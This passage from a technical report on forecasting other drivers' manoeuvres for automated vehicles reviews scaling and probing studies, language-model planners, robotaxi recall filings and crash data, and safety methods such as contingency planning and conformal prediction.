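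They then picked two scenario types, out of 23, on which the network did badly, and added examples of each while keeping the total at 2 million. Judging by the labels, one type is a lane change involving a side road and the other is a move from a side road onto a main road or highway.

| Scenario type | Training examples | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change involving a side road | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 |
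| Side road to main road | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 |

The error fell by 33% for the lane change and by 25% for the move onto the main road (the paper gives 22.8%, which does not match its own figures). Under the power law above, a 33% reduction would take about eight times as much driving of every kind, or some 14 million extra examples. Here, fewer than 17,000 well-chosen examples were enough. This comparison assumes that errors on rare scenarios fall at the same rate as the average, which Zheng and colleagues did not test. They also chose types with much room for improvement, and the comparison does not show whether predictions for the other 21 types got worse.

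A separate experiment suggests that scale can help with combinations missing from the training data. Zheng and colleagues removed all examples of steering around an obstacle at highway speed, but kept fast driving and slow steering around obstacles. With 50,000 training examples, the network's error on the missing manoeuvre was larger than on similar manoeuvres it had trained on. With 2 million, it was smaller than on some of them. A cut-in also combines familiar movements, but the result may not extend to predicting one, because the network was planning the ego vehicle's own path with full knowledge of its speed and route.

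### Looking for the forecast inside the model

A driving model can score well without forecasting its neighbours, for example by following the car in front at a safe distance. In June 2026, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested whether larger training sets improve the forecasts inside the model as well as the driving. (They are a different team from the Jeon and colleagues who borrowed intersection recordings.)

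Their main tool is the linear probe. The network represents each vehicle as a list of 128 numbers. The researchers freeze the network and train a very simple classifier on those numbers. For each possible answer, the classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. Such a simple classifier can succeed only if the network has already put the information into an easily readable form.

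The probe predicts where a surrounding vehicle will be 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds later, on an 8 by 8 grid of 12.5 m squares centred on the ego vehicle. Jeon and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the network's raw inputs and subtracted its score from the first probe's score to measure what the network's own processing adds.

They probed three models:

- **Behaviour cloning**, a transformer that learns to copy the actions of recorded drivers, trained on 100 to 80,000 scenes.
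- **Reinforcement learning**, a policy that learns by trial and error in simulation, trained on 100 to 10,000 scenes.
- **SMART**, an existing model that forecasts the paths of several vehicles as motion tokens.

The scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The simulator could not handle traffic lights or overpasses, so the team removed scenes that contained them, which cut the set from over 400,000 scenes to about 90,000.

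In simulation, the behaviour-cloning model hit other vehicles in 18.3% of cases after training on 100 scenes and 7.3% after 10,000. With 80,000 scenes the rate was still 7.3%. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the model's processing added to the accuracy of forecasts 1 second ahead.

| Type of motion | 100 scenes | 10,000 scenes | 80,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4.1 | 12.8 | 11.5 |
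| Uncategorised | 3.8 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| Turning | 1.2 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Reversing | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

The gains were largest for straight and uncategorised driving, which make up over 80% of the trajectories, and smallest for reversing, which makes up less than 1%. Between 10,000 and 80,000 scenes, the gains for the two common types shrank slightly, while the gain for reversing kept growing. More data may still help with rare motion, but the reversing results were unstable. The probe's forecasts for surrounding vehicles were also poor overall, with a macro F1 that stayed below 0.10, compared with over 0.50 for the ego vehicle's future position.

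The levelling-off after 10,000 scenes is limited evidence against scaling up, because the behaviour-cloning network had 1.4 million weights at every data size. Baniodeh and colleagues found that the network should grow faster than the data, so a larger one might have kept improving.

### Late signals before a collision

Jeon and colleagues next examined simulated episodes that ended in a collision. They took the probe's probability that a vehicle would occupy each grid square and compared its value shortly before impact with its average over whole episodes. If the model had forecast the collision, the probability near the ego vehicle would have been unusually high several seconds ahead. For behaviour cloning, the differences from the average were small and scattered 4, 3 and 2 seconds before the collision, and became concentrated near the ego vehicle only in the last second (10 steps). The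 pattern was similar for reinforcement learning, but there were far fewer collisions to analyse. Hard braking at 8 m/s² reduces speed by only 8 m/s in 1 second, so a forecast this late seldom prevents a crash between vehicles that are closing fast.

These episodes all ended in a collision, so the analysis leaves out cases where the model forecast a danger early and avoided it. The result shows that late forecasts accompany crashes, but not how often the model's forecasts are late in general.

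To test whether the internal forecast affects the plan, the researchers changed the forecast. They added the probe's weights for a chosen square to the numbers representing a surrounding vehicle, which pushes the network towards forecasting the vehicle in that square. The rest of the network then ran as usual, and a second probe read out the ego vehicle's planned position. Some changes put the surrounding vehicle's forecast position in the ego vehicle's path, and others replaced a wrong forecast with the correct one.

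| Model | Plan adapted to a new conflict | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

Each model's plan responded as intended in about 60% of cases. The behaviour-cloning model changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 where it should have. In one failure, the researchers made the car ahead move faster, but the self-driving car's plan stayed the same.

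This is evidence that internal forecasts influence planning, but it has limits. The researchers chose and labelled the cases by hand, and there were only 34 corrections across the three models. They read the new plan from a probe instead of driving the vehicle with it, so the test does not show that the corrections reduce crashes. The grid is also too coarse for many manoeuvres in this report. A lane change moves a car about 3.5 m sideways, which often leaves it in the same column of squares. The line between the two middle columns runs through the ego vehicle, so a car that cuts in and settles straight ahead sits on the boundary. The four types of motion do not include lane changes or cut-ins.

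### Driving models that use language

Like TOKEN in the previous section, some newer planners use a language model's general knowledge to make up for missing driving examples. Many build on vision-language models, which process images and text together. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second recordings from south-west Germany. The set concentrates on situations such as road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 km/h.

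Each planner below plans the ego vehicle's next 5 seconds in scenes it was not trained on. A plan scores 10 if it matches the human driver's, 7 if it has the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 if it is reasonable but does not follow the navigation instruction, and 0 if it leads to a crash. Jerky or winding paths lose points.

| Planner | Reasons before planning | Average score | Average position error |
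|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | no | 3.29 | 10.90 m |
| DMAD | no | 3.52 | 10.04 m |
| Epona | no | 2.74 | 17.67 m |
| AutoVLA | yes | 3.13 | 22.12 m |
| OneVL | yes | 3.91 | 3.70 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | yes | 4.69 | 3.30 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | yes | 5.06 | 2.51 m |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cope better with rare scenes. Three of the four do, but the fourth, AutoVLA, has the largest error in the table. The reasoning itself seems to contribute little. When the researchers hid or removed it, the scores of AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models rose slightly and OneVL's fell by 0.06. The advantage of the better models more likely comes from their size, design or training data, which the test did not separate.

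The written reasoning also often failed to match the plan. Across ten models, at least one stated action, such as slowing down or steering left, differed from the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenes. For all but the two Alpamayo models, which were the best planners in the test, carrying out the stated actions with a simple model of the car's motion scored better than the original plan. A model's reasoning may therefore mention that a van is about to pull out while its planned path makes no allowance for the van.

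All of these results are open-loop. The general-purpose models tested included Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are their makers' smaller, faster models, so stronger ones may do better.

### Forecasting neighbours with language models

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes questions about how surrounding objects will move. Its dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from four US cities. The questions come in several formats, two of which gave very different results. A predicted path counted as a hit if its average error over 5 seconds was at most 1 m.

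| Model | Multiple-choice answers correct | Paths within 1 m | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.9% | 0.0% | 38.2 m |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.9% | 0.0% | 425.7 m |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained further on nuReasoning | 92.5% | 0.2% | 16.3 m |

Further training made the multiple-choice answers much more accurate, but the predicted paths were still too inaccurate for checking collisions. A few absurd answers could inflate the average error, but they could not explain a hit rate near zero. Some of the reference answers are approximate, because the dataset uses constant-speed estimates for objects that could not be tracked into the future.

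Language supervision did help in a planning test on the same dataset. A planner trained only on paths scored 65.0 out of 100. The same design scored 73.1 when it also learned to describe the scene, explain decisions and judge alternative actions. Writing out the reasoning while driving did not help further. In a version trained on decisions only, it changed the score from 70.9 to 70.2 and raised the computing time from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel 34 m.

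The way Huang and colleagues selected clips limits what these scores mean. They included a clip only if an unusual vehicle or object made the ego vehicle do something, such as brake, yield or change lane. A car that reversed or made a U-turn without affecting the ego vehicle would not have been enough. The test therefore contains few unusual but harmless situations, and provides little evidence of how often a model would brake for a driver who poses no threat.

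*EventDrive* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel almost instantly instead of taking whole pictures. Its prediction questions ask whether a surrounding object will change speed or direction. Models that used only ordinary pictures were weak at inferring motion, while those that used only event data did well on speed and direction but poorly on appearance. Combining the two improved results on all tasks. This supports better sensing as an alternative to adding data, but the prediction questions make up under 3% of the benchmark, and their two labels do not specifically identify a cut-in or a U-turn.

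### What scale has and has not been shown to fix

There is good evidence that more data and larger networks lower the average error of forecasts for surrounding vehicles, and that increasing both together reduces failures in simulation. There is also fairly good evidence that extra examples of a chosen scenario help the ego vehicle plan for it. These results do not show that forecasts of a particular rare manoeuvre by another driver improve enough to act on. The closest evidence is the slow improvement on reversing cars in the study of linear probes, which kept the network the same size.

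More data and larger models can make up for a shortage of examples, but they can't change the low odds of a cut-in or the ambiguity of a driver's early motion. An experiment could settle the question by enlarging the network and the data together and reporting, at each size, recall and false alarms for predictions made several seconds before surrounding vehicles cut in, make a U-turn or reverse.

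## What has happened on the road when a forecast was wrong?

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in vehicles on US roads must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In four of these reports, a robotaxi company linked a crash to a wrong forecast of another vehicle's movement. Two came from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, one from Waymo and one from Zoox. Each company owned all the affected cars and had updated their software before filing.

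### Cruise, June 2022: a car that did not turn right

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software forecast that this car would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car. An emergency feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car then left its lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

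Most drivers in a right-turn lane turn right, so the lane was good evidence for a right turn, but the car's speed was evidence against it. A car following a curve with a radius of 10 m at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) needs a sideways acceleration of about 32 m/s², roughly four times what ordinary tyres can provide. To slow to 20 mph for that corner, a driver braking at 6 m/s² would have to start about 20 m before it. Cruise does not state how far the car was from the corner when the software made its forecast, so the driver may still have had room to slow down.

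Cruise counted one such event in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 22,000 turns to 1 in 5 million. The total also includes turns that did not test this forecast. If only 100 of the turns involved a speeding car in a right-turn lane, the software would have failed in 1% of the relevant cases, but Cruise does not report how many did.

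After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where they drove. On 6 July, it installed an update that improved forecasts in similar conditions, then gradually reintroduced the turns. Cruise concluded that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. The police report put most of the blame on the other driver.

### Cruise, March 2023: a bus that hid its own front

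On 23 March 2023, a bendy bus in San Francisco pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car's software detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. The bus then slowed down. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and the rear section as following it. The car braked too late and ran into the back of the bus.

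The software relied on an outdated estimate of the front section, although the car's sensors had a current view of the rear section and the software could have used its slowing instead. It is often sensible to assume that a hidden object keeps moving as before, and when Kılınç and colleagues simulated blocked sensors, repeating the last known reading barely reduced accuracy. However, the assumption becomes less reliable with every second since the last sighting.

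The error occurred only if the software detected both sections of the bus, the rear then hid the front, and the bus then slowed close to the car within a few seconds. Cruise found that a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, had introduced the problem. It installed a correction on its 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash.

### Waymo, December 2023: a pickup towed backwards

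On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a centre turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned to one side, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt.

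Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the problem to a wrong forecast of the towed vehicle's motion, but does not specify the predicted path. Waymo says the pickup was "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle". The software probably predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the truck, as a trailer normally does, and leave the lane clear.

The second collision shows a risk specific to fleets. If two human drivers each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging the pickup, the chance of both misjudging it would be 1%. But two cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they approach the same object in similar conditions. A situation that a fleet encounters only once in millions of miles can therefore cause several crashes within hours.

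Waymo began installing an update on 20 December 2023 and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022.

### Zoox, April 2025: a car that crept forward and stopped

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a software defect that could arise when a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, plan a path based on that forecast, and have too little time to respond if the car stopped instead.

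Zoox does not describe the path the robotaxi took. A planner that expects a car to cross the robotaxi's lane might, for example, steer to pass behind the car. If the car stops instead, the robotaxi is heading towards it.

In Zoox's simulations, the problem occurred only above 40 mph, probably in part because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car needs about 8 m to stop from 25 mph, 20 m from 40 mph and 25 m from 45 mph.

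The crash also shows that false alarms can be dangerous. The 9% alarm threshold in the earlier example suits only a mild response. If the response is a swerve that makes a false alarm half as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 33%. A planner therefore needs reliable probabilities and a different threshold for each response.

Zoox stopped all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, it resumed them in areas where the maximum speed was below 40 mph. By 17 April, it had updated all 270 affected vehicles and resumed driving everywhere.

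### Three kinds of error

The four crashes involved a rule-breaking manoeuvre, two unusual vehicles and an overconfident forecast of a plausible manoeuvre.

| Crash | Software's forecast | What the vehicle did | Kind of error | Days from crash to completed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, June 2022 | turn right into the Cruise car's path | went straight | rule-breaking manoeuvre | 33 |
| Cruise, March 2023 | keep moving forward | slowed down | unusual vehicle, partly hidden | 2 |
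| Waymo, December 2023 | probably follow the tow truck | stayed at an angle across the lane | unusual vehicle | 32 |
| Zoox, April 2025 | pull out into the lane | stopped | overconfidence in a plausible manoeuvre | 9 |

The Zoox crash happened because the software failed on ordinary behaviour, so it does not fit the usual account of rare manoeuvres. Drivers often edge out of a driveway and wait for a gap. Training the software on more examples of cars that do pull out could even have made the error more likely. It needed to leave room for the car to either pull out or wait until the other driver's intention was clear.

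The 2022 Cruise crash was also partly a false alarm, because the software braked for a right turn that the other car never made, and partly a miss, because it did not anticipate that the car would go straight. In the other two crashes, the software underestimated how long a vehicle would block the lane. A forecaster that predicted obstruction sooner might have prevented those two crashes but would not have prevented the Zoox one.

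The errors also fit poorly into the lists of manoeuvres that most forecasting studies use. In ordinary traffic, a model can be accurate on common classes such as slowing down and going straight. The bus was hard to forecast because its rear section hid its front, and the pickup was hard to forecast because it did not move in the direction it was pointing. A test that reports only recall for each manoeuvre would not reveal either problem.

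### Crashes that left little time

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, and the agency publishes the reports in a data file. The companies write the descriptions themselves, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that the data may be incomplete or unverified. The file has no separate web page for each crash, but independent sites reproduce individual entries. The six reports below, all from 2026, are examples rather than a representative sample. In each, another driver did something that would have been hard to foresee.

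The closest parallel to the Cruise crash of 2022 happened in Phoenix in May. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15174* (2026), a Waymo car was entering an intersection on a green light when a pickup in the right-turn lane of the cross street entered on red and moved left. A right turn would have kept the pickup away from the Waymo car's lane. The Waymo car braked and steered right, but the pickup hit its left side, and two passengers who were not wearing seat belts went to hospital with moderate injuries. At its listed speed of 22 mph, with a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the Waymo car would have needed about 1.7 seconds and 11 m to stop.

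In Atlanta in January, a car turned right on a red light into the lane of a Waymo car that was leaving the intersection at 28 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13546* (2026). The turning car's front left corner hit the Waymo car's right side. In the Zoox crash, the other car also approached from the side but did not pull out. A system that always predicted the same behaviour from such cars, whether pulling out or waiting, would have been wrong in one of the two crashes.

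Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14974* (2026), from Dallas in May, describes a car that tried to move from the far left lane to the far right lane in one go and cut off an Avride-operated car travelling at 17 mph. A forecaster trained mostly on single lane changes might predict that such a car would move only as far as the middle lane.

A forecast would have helped less in the other three crashes:

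- In July, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow line and hit the front left of a Waymo car, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*.
- In September, a speeding SUV in Los Angeles crossed three lanes and hit a Waymo car head-on while the Waymo car was slowing to yield. The Machine Record reproduces Waymo's account, in which the impact pushed the robotaxi backwards into a streetlight. Stopping earlier would not by itself have taken the Waymo car out of the SUV's path.
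- In January, a Waymo car was waiting in a queue at a red light in Tempe when a wrong-way driver ran the light, hit another car and then hit the Waymo car. The car in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13817* (2026) was stationary, so even a perfect forecast would probably have given it no way out.

These descriptions record what the vehicles did but not what the software forecast. The Waymo car in Phoenix may have predicted the pickup's movement a second before braking, or not at all. We therefore can't count these crashes as forecasting failures, even when the other driver's manoeuvre was rare.

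### How unusual such crashes are

Most reported crashes are much more ordinary. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, NHTSA, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which automated driving was active at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, 31% were rear-end collisions and 21% were sideswipes or angled contacts between vehicles travelling in the same direction. Another 20% were a mixed group, mostly other vehicles reversing into the automated one. Turns across or into another vehicle's path made up 5%, and head-on crashes 1%.

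The automated vehicle had stopped in about 60% of the crashes that happened with automated driving engaged. When both vehicles were travelling in the same direction, the other vehicle struck the automated one in 97% of rear-end collisions and 94% of sideswipes. Only 18% of the driverless cars hit in sideswipes were going straight, the situation closest to a cut-in. Most of the others were stopped, parked or picking up a passenger.

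However, rare types of crash are often the most serious. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They judged that 83% of head-on crashes and 72% of side-on crashes possibly met that standard, but only 11% of same-direction sideswipes and 7% of reversing crashes (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Counting all crashes equally therefore understates the importance of a driver who runs a red light or crosses the centre line.

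The same study found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates that were 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

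Waymo has since reported that, over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The IIHS researchers found a similar reduction, 81%, with a different method. The table shows Waymo's results for crashes between vehicles in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
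|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 241 | 12 | 95% fewer |
| Sideways contact | 23 | 3 | 87% fewer |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 | 41% fewer |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 | not statistically significant |

The large reduction in crashes at intersections suggests that Waymo's cars usually cope with other drivers there, despite crashes like the one in Phoenix. But accurate forecasts, cautious speeds and fast braking all reduce crashes, and crash rates do not separate their effects. The smaller, uncertain difference for head-on crashes is consistent with the two Los Angeles reports, in which the Waymo car had little chance to get out of the way.

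Both comparisons also exclude freeways from the figures for human drivers, so they are of little use for judging the freeway lane changes that most forecasting research is about. The IIHS comparison is independent, but it relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that Waymo filed. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so the researchers could not calculate comparable rates for Zoox or Cruise.

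### What recall filings cannot show

Each of the four filings followed a crash, so they do not show how often forecasts were wrong without causing harm. If a car in a right-turn lane goes straight when no vehicle is in its way, a forecast that it would turn is still wrong, but the company files no recall. The filings also leave out near misses and unnecessary braking. Apart from Cruise's count of left turns, they do not give the number of similar situations the software handled correctly.

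Recalls also depend on decisions by companies and regulators. Cruise filed its 2022 report after discussions in which NHTSA suggested a recall notice as the way to inform the public. The number of such recalls could rise or fall because companies change what they choose to file, even if the quality of forecasts stays the same. Many recalls have nothing to do with forecasting other vehicles. For example, Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

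The filings give too little technical detail to identify why a forecast failed. Cruise in 2023 and Waymo both marked the form's section on the cause as "not reported", and Zoox mostly used that section to repeat its description of the defect. None of the filings gives the probability that the software assigned to the wrong forecast, or the other forecasts it considered. The pickup crash might have resulted from too few training examples, a rule about how trailers move or a weakness in tracking, each of which would need a different fix.

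It can be unclear whether forecasting was the problem. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride after 16 crashes (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Videos showed Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, and failing to slow for or avoid vehicles entering the lane ahead. The second problem could result from a missed detection, a wrong forecast or a planner that did not act on a correct forecast. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed in August, covers only the cars' own sideways manoeuvres, which the software could carry out "with high confidence" without leaving enough room. Avride's updates block lane changes when the software identifies a possible conflict, which would not necessarily improve its forecasts of other vehicles.

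Finally, a filing records a company's own judgement that its update works. Cruise's statement that the bus scenario "would not recur" does not cover other vehicles with a hidden section, such as a lorry with a trailer. Even a narrow fix may fail. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which broke a traffic rule but did not involve a wrong forecast. In November 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a query into that recall after identifying a large number of such incidents. Most of them happened after the date when Waymo said it had fully installed the corrected software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

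## How can an automated vehicle stay safe when a forecast may be wrong?

The software updates that followed the four robotaxi crashes each corrected one kind of wrong forecast. Other kinds will remain, because drivers about to make different manoeuvres can drive alike for several seconds. Engineers therefore also try to limit the harm a wrong forecast can do.

### What a second of warning is worth

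Suppose a car cuts in 15 m ahead while the ego vehicle is closing on it at 10 m/s, and the car then holds its speed. If the ego vehicle brakes steadily, the closing speed falls from 10 m/s to zero and averages 5 m/s, so the gap lasts 3 seconds. Losing 10 m/s in 3 seconds takes a deceleration of 3.3 m/s². If braking starts *t* seconds after the cut-in, the vehicle has less room:

deceleration needed = *v*² / (2 × (*d* − *v* × *t*))

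Here *v* is the closing speed and *d* the gap at the moment of the cut-in. A negative *t* means braking starts before the cut-in.

| Braking starts | Gap at that moment | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s before the cut-in | 40 m | 1.3 m/s² |
| 1 s before | 25 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| at the cut-in | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 0.75 s after | 7.5 m | 6.7 m/s² |
| 1 s after | 5 m | 10.0 m/s² |

Few cars can brake at much more than 8 m/s² on a dry road, so in this example the ego vehicle has less than 0.9 seconds to react. The forecaster in Manzour and colleagues' simulation gave about 2.5 seconds of warning, and starting to brake that early lets the vehicle slow gently instead of making an emergency stop. Gentle slowing also does little harm if the other car stays in its lane, so the alarm threshold can be low when the response is mild.

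### One opening action for several futures

A planner that relies on the most probable forecast is badly placed when a less probable one comes true. Contingency planning prepares for several futures at once:

1. The forecaster outputs several possible futures for the surrounding vehicles.
2. The designer chooses a branching time, such as 1 second from now.
3. The planner looks for one opening action to use in every future until the branching time, and a separate continuation for each future after it.
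4. The vehicle carries out the opening, and the planner repeats the process with new sensor data.

*CoPlanner* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate the futures. It compares plans by their cost, which is

cost of the opening + average cost of the continuations, with every future counting equally

Take the same car one second earlier, when it is 25 m ahead in the next lane and may or may not cut in.

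| Opening second | Braking needed afterwards if the car cuts in | Speed lost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 3.3 m/s² | none |
| Ease off at 2 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 2 m/s |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² | 6 m/s |

Easing off is a reasonable first move whether or not the other vehicle cuts in, and it gives the planner more time to decide. If the planner needs another 0.75 seconds to be sure of the cut-in, the braking needed rises to 6.7 m/s² for a vehicle that has held its speed, but stays at 2.0 m/s² for one that has kept easing off.

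*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) also samples many possible futures from the forecaster, but adjusts a single sequence of controls against all of them, penalising discomfort, slow progress and danger. A plan without branches has to suit every sampled future throughout, so it tends to be more cautious than one that lets the vehicle respond differently once it sees which future is unfolding.

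The main objection is that the planner prepares only for the futures it receives. A small random sample usually misses an unlikely manoeuvre. If a cut-in with a probability of 1% appears among ten sampled futures, weighting them equally gives it at least 10% of the total weight. For the same scene, the planner can therefore ignore the cut-in or overrate it, depending on the sample. It could avoid this by always including a path for each manoeuvre on a fixed list and weighting each path by its probability, but that brings back the problem of manoeuvres missing from the list.

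Choosing a branching time also means guessing when the other driver's intention will be clear. If the plan branches after 1 second but the intention is still unclear after 2 seconds, the plan may have no good continuation. In a study by Quintanar and colleagues, people watching motorway video needed 1.2 seconds on average to recognise a lane change after its first visible sign.

Finally, other drivers react to the ego vehicle. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a planner passive if it takes the forecasts of other vehicles as given, and active if it models how they respond to the ego vehicle's actions. A passive planner does not model how slowing down for a possible cut-in widens the gap and may encourage the other driver to move in.

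When a planner is a single neural network, engineers have no explicit list of predicted futures to inspect. In the probing study by Jeon and colleagues, changing the network's internal forecast changed the plan as intended only about 60% of the time.

### Testing and correcting the stated probabilities

Alarm thresholds and weighted plans both need well-calibrated probabilities. The usual measure of calibration, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, can hide a large error on rare cases. Suppose a model correctly gives 9,800 cars a 0.1% chance of changing lanes, but gives another 200 cars a 30% chance when 60% of them change lanes. The average gap is only 0.6 percentage points, even though the model understates the risk by half for the cars most likely to change lanes.

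Small probabilities also take a lot of data to check. If 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of cutting in, about 10 will do so on average, but the number could plausibly be as low as 4 or as high as 16 by chance.

A correction fitted on separate data improved the model of Kılınç and colleagues, but their data contained equal numbers of lane-change and lane-keeping cases, so the correction would need refitting for ordinary traffic.

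Conformal prediction produces a region with a guaranteed hit rate instead of a corrected probability. For a forecast position, it works like this:

1. Set aside *n* recorded cases that played no part in training.
2. For each one, measure how far the vehicle ended up from its forecast position.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at rank (*n* + 1) × 95%, rounded up.
4. Draw a circle of that radius around every new forecast, and have the planner stay out of it.

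With 999 cases, the radius is the 950th smallest error. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, and in 950 of them it lies within the circle. The 95% guarantee therefore holds no matter how poor the forecaster is, as long as the new case comes from the same mix of traffic as the recorded ones.

The guarantee holds on average over that mix, but not necessarily for each manoeuvre. If lane keeping, left changes and right changes occur in the ratio 80:1:1, about 24 of the 999 cases are lane changes. The circle may exclude 49 cases, so it can exclude every lane change and still meet the guarantee. Wirthmüller and colleagues found much larger forecast errors for lane changes than for lane following, so this is a realistic danger.

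Calibrating each manoeuvre separately gives each its own guarantee, but a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 examples of the manoeuvre and a 99% guarantee at least 99. The freeway data of Deo and colleagues contain eight left cut-ins, which allow a guarantee of at most 8 out of 9, or 89%. Even with 19 examples, the 95% is an average over the sets of 19 that a developer might have collected. About one set in ten would give a circle that covers less than 89% of future cases.

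The planner also does not know which manoeuvre a car will make, so it must use the circle for every manoeuvre it cannot rule out. If the circles for lane changes are several metres wide, the ego vehicle will keep its distance from many cars that never leave their lane.

### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

The ego vehicle could also drive more cautiously whenever a scene is unlike the training data. The forecasting network represents each scene as a list of numbers. One method measures how far a new scene's numbers are from those of the nearest training scenes, and raises an alarm if the distance is unusually large.

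Another method trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their forecasts. Suppose five networks give a car a 2%, 5%, 10%, 35% and 60% chance of changing lanes. The average is about 22%, but the wide spread suggests that the networks had little relevant data to learn from. If all five had given 22%, the uncertainty would more likely be because the car's motion is ambiguous.

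SAML provides some evidence that unusual motion can be measured. Its tail index measures how unusual a vehicle's situation is, and SAML's errors on the hardest cases grew when the index was removed. But SAML uses the index to adjust its own forecast, so the experiment does not show how well such an index would work as a warning to the planner.

False alarms limit how strongly the planner can respond to a warning. If a detector checks the scene once a second and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary scenes, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. If a scene that is new in a way that matters comes up once in 100 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for each such scene. The response then has to be mild, such as a slightly longer following distance. A full stop would also be dangerous, since other vehicles run into stopped automated vehicles far more often than the reverse.

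The more basic objection is that a scene can look familiar and still be hard to forecast. In the crowded pedestrian scene that Makansi and colleagues examined, the network placed hard cases close to easy ones, so a detector based on distance would have classed the hard cases as normal. Such a detector might well flag a pickup being towed backwards at an angle, but it probably would not flag a car edging out of a driveway, as in the Zoox recall, because that is an everyday sight.

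### Keeping a distance that needs no forecast

The fourth approach does not depend on knowing what the other driver will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, defines a following distance that is safe as long as the vehicle in front behaves within stated limits:

safe distance = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*ₘᵢₙ) − *v*f² / (2*b*ₘₐₓ)

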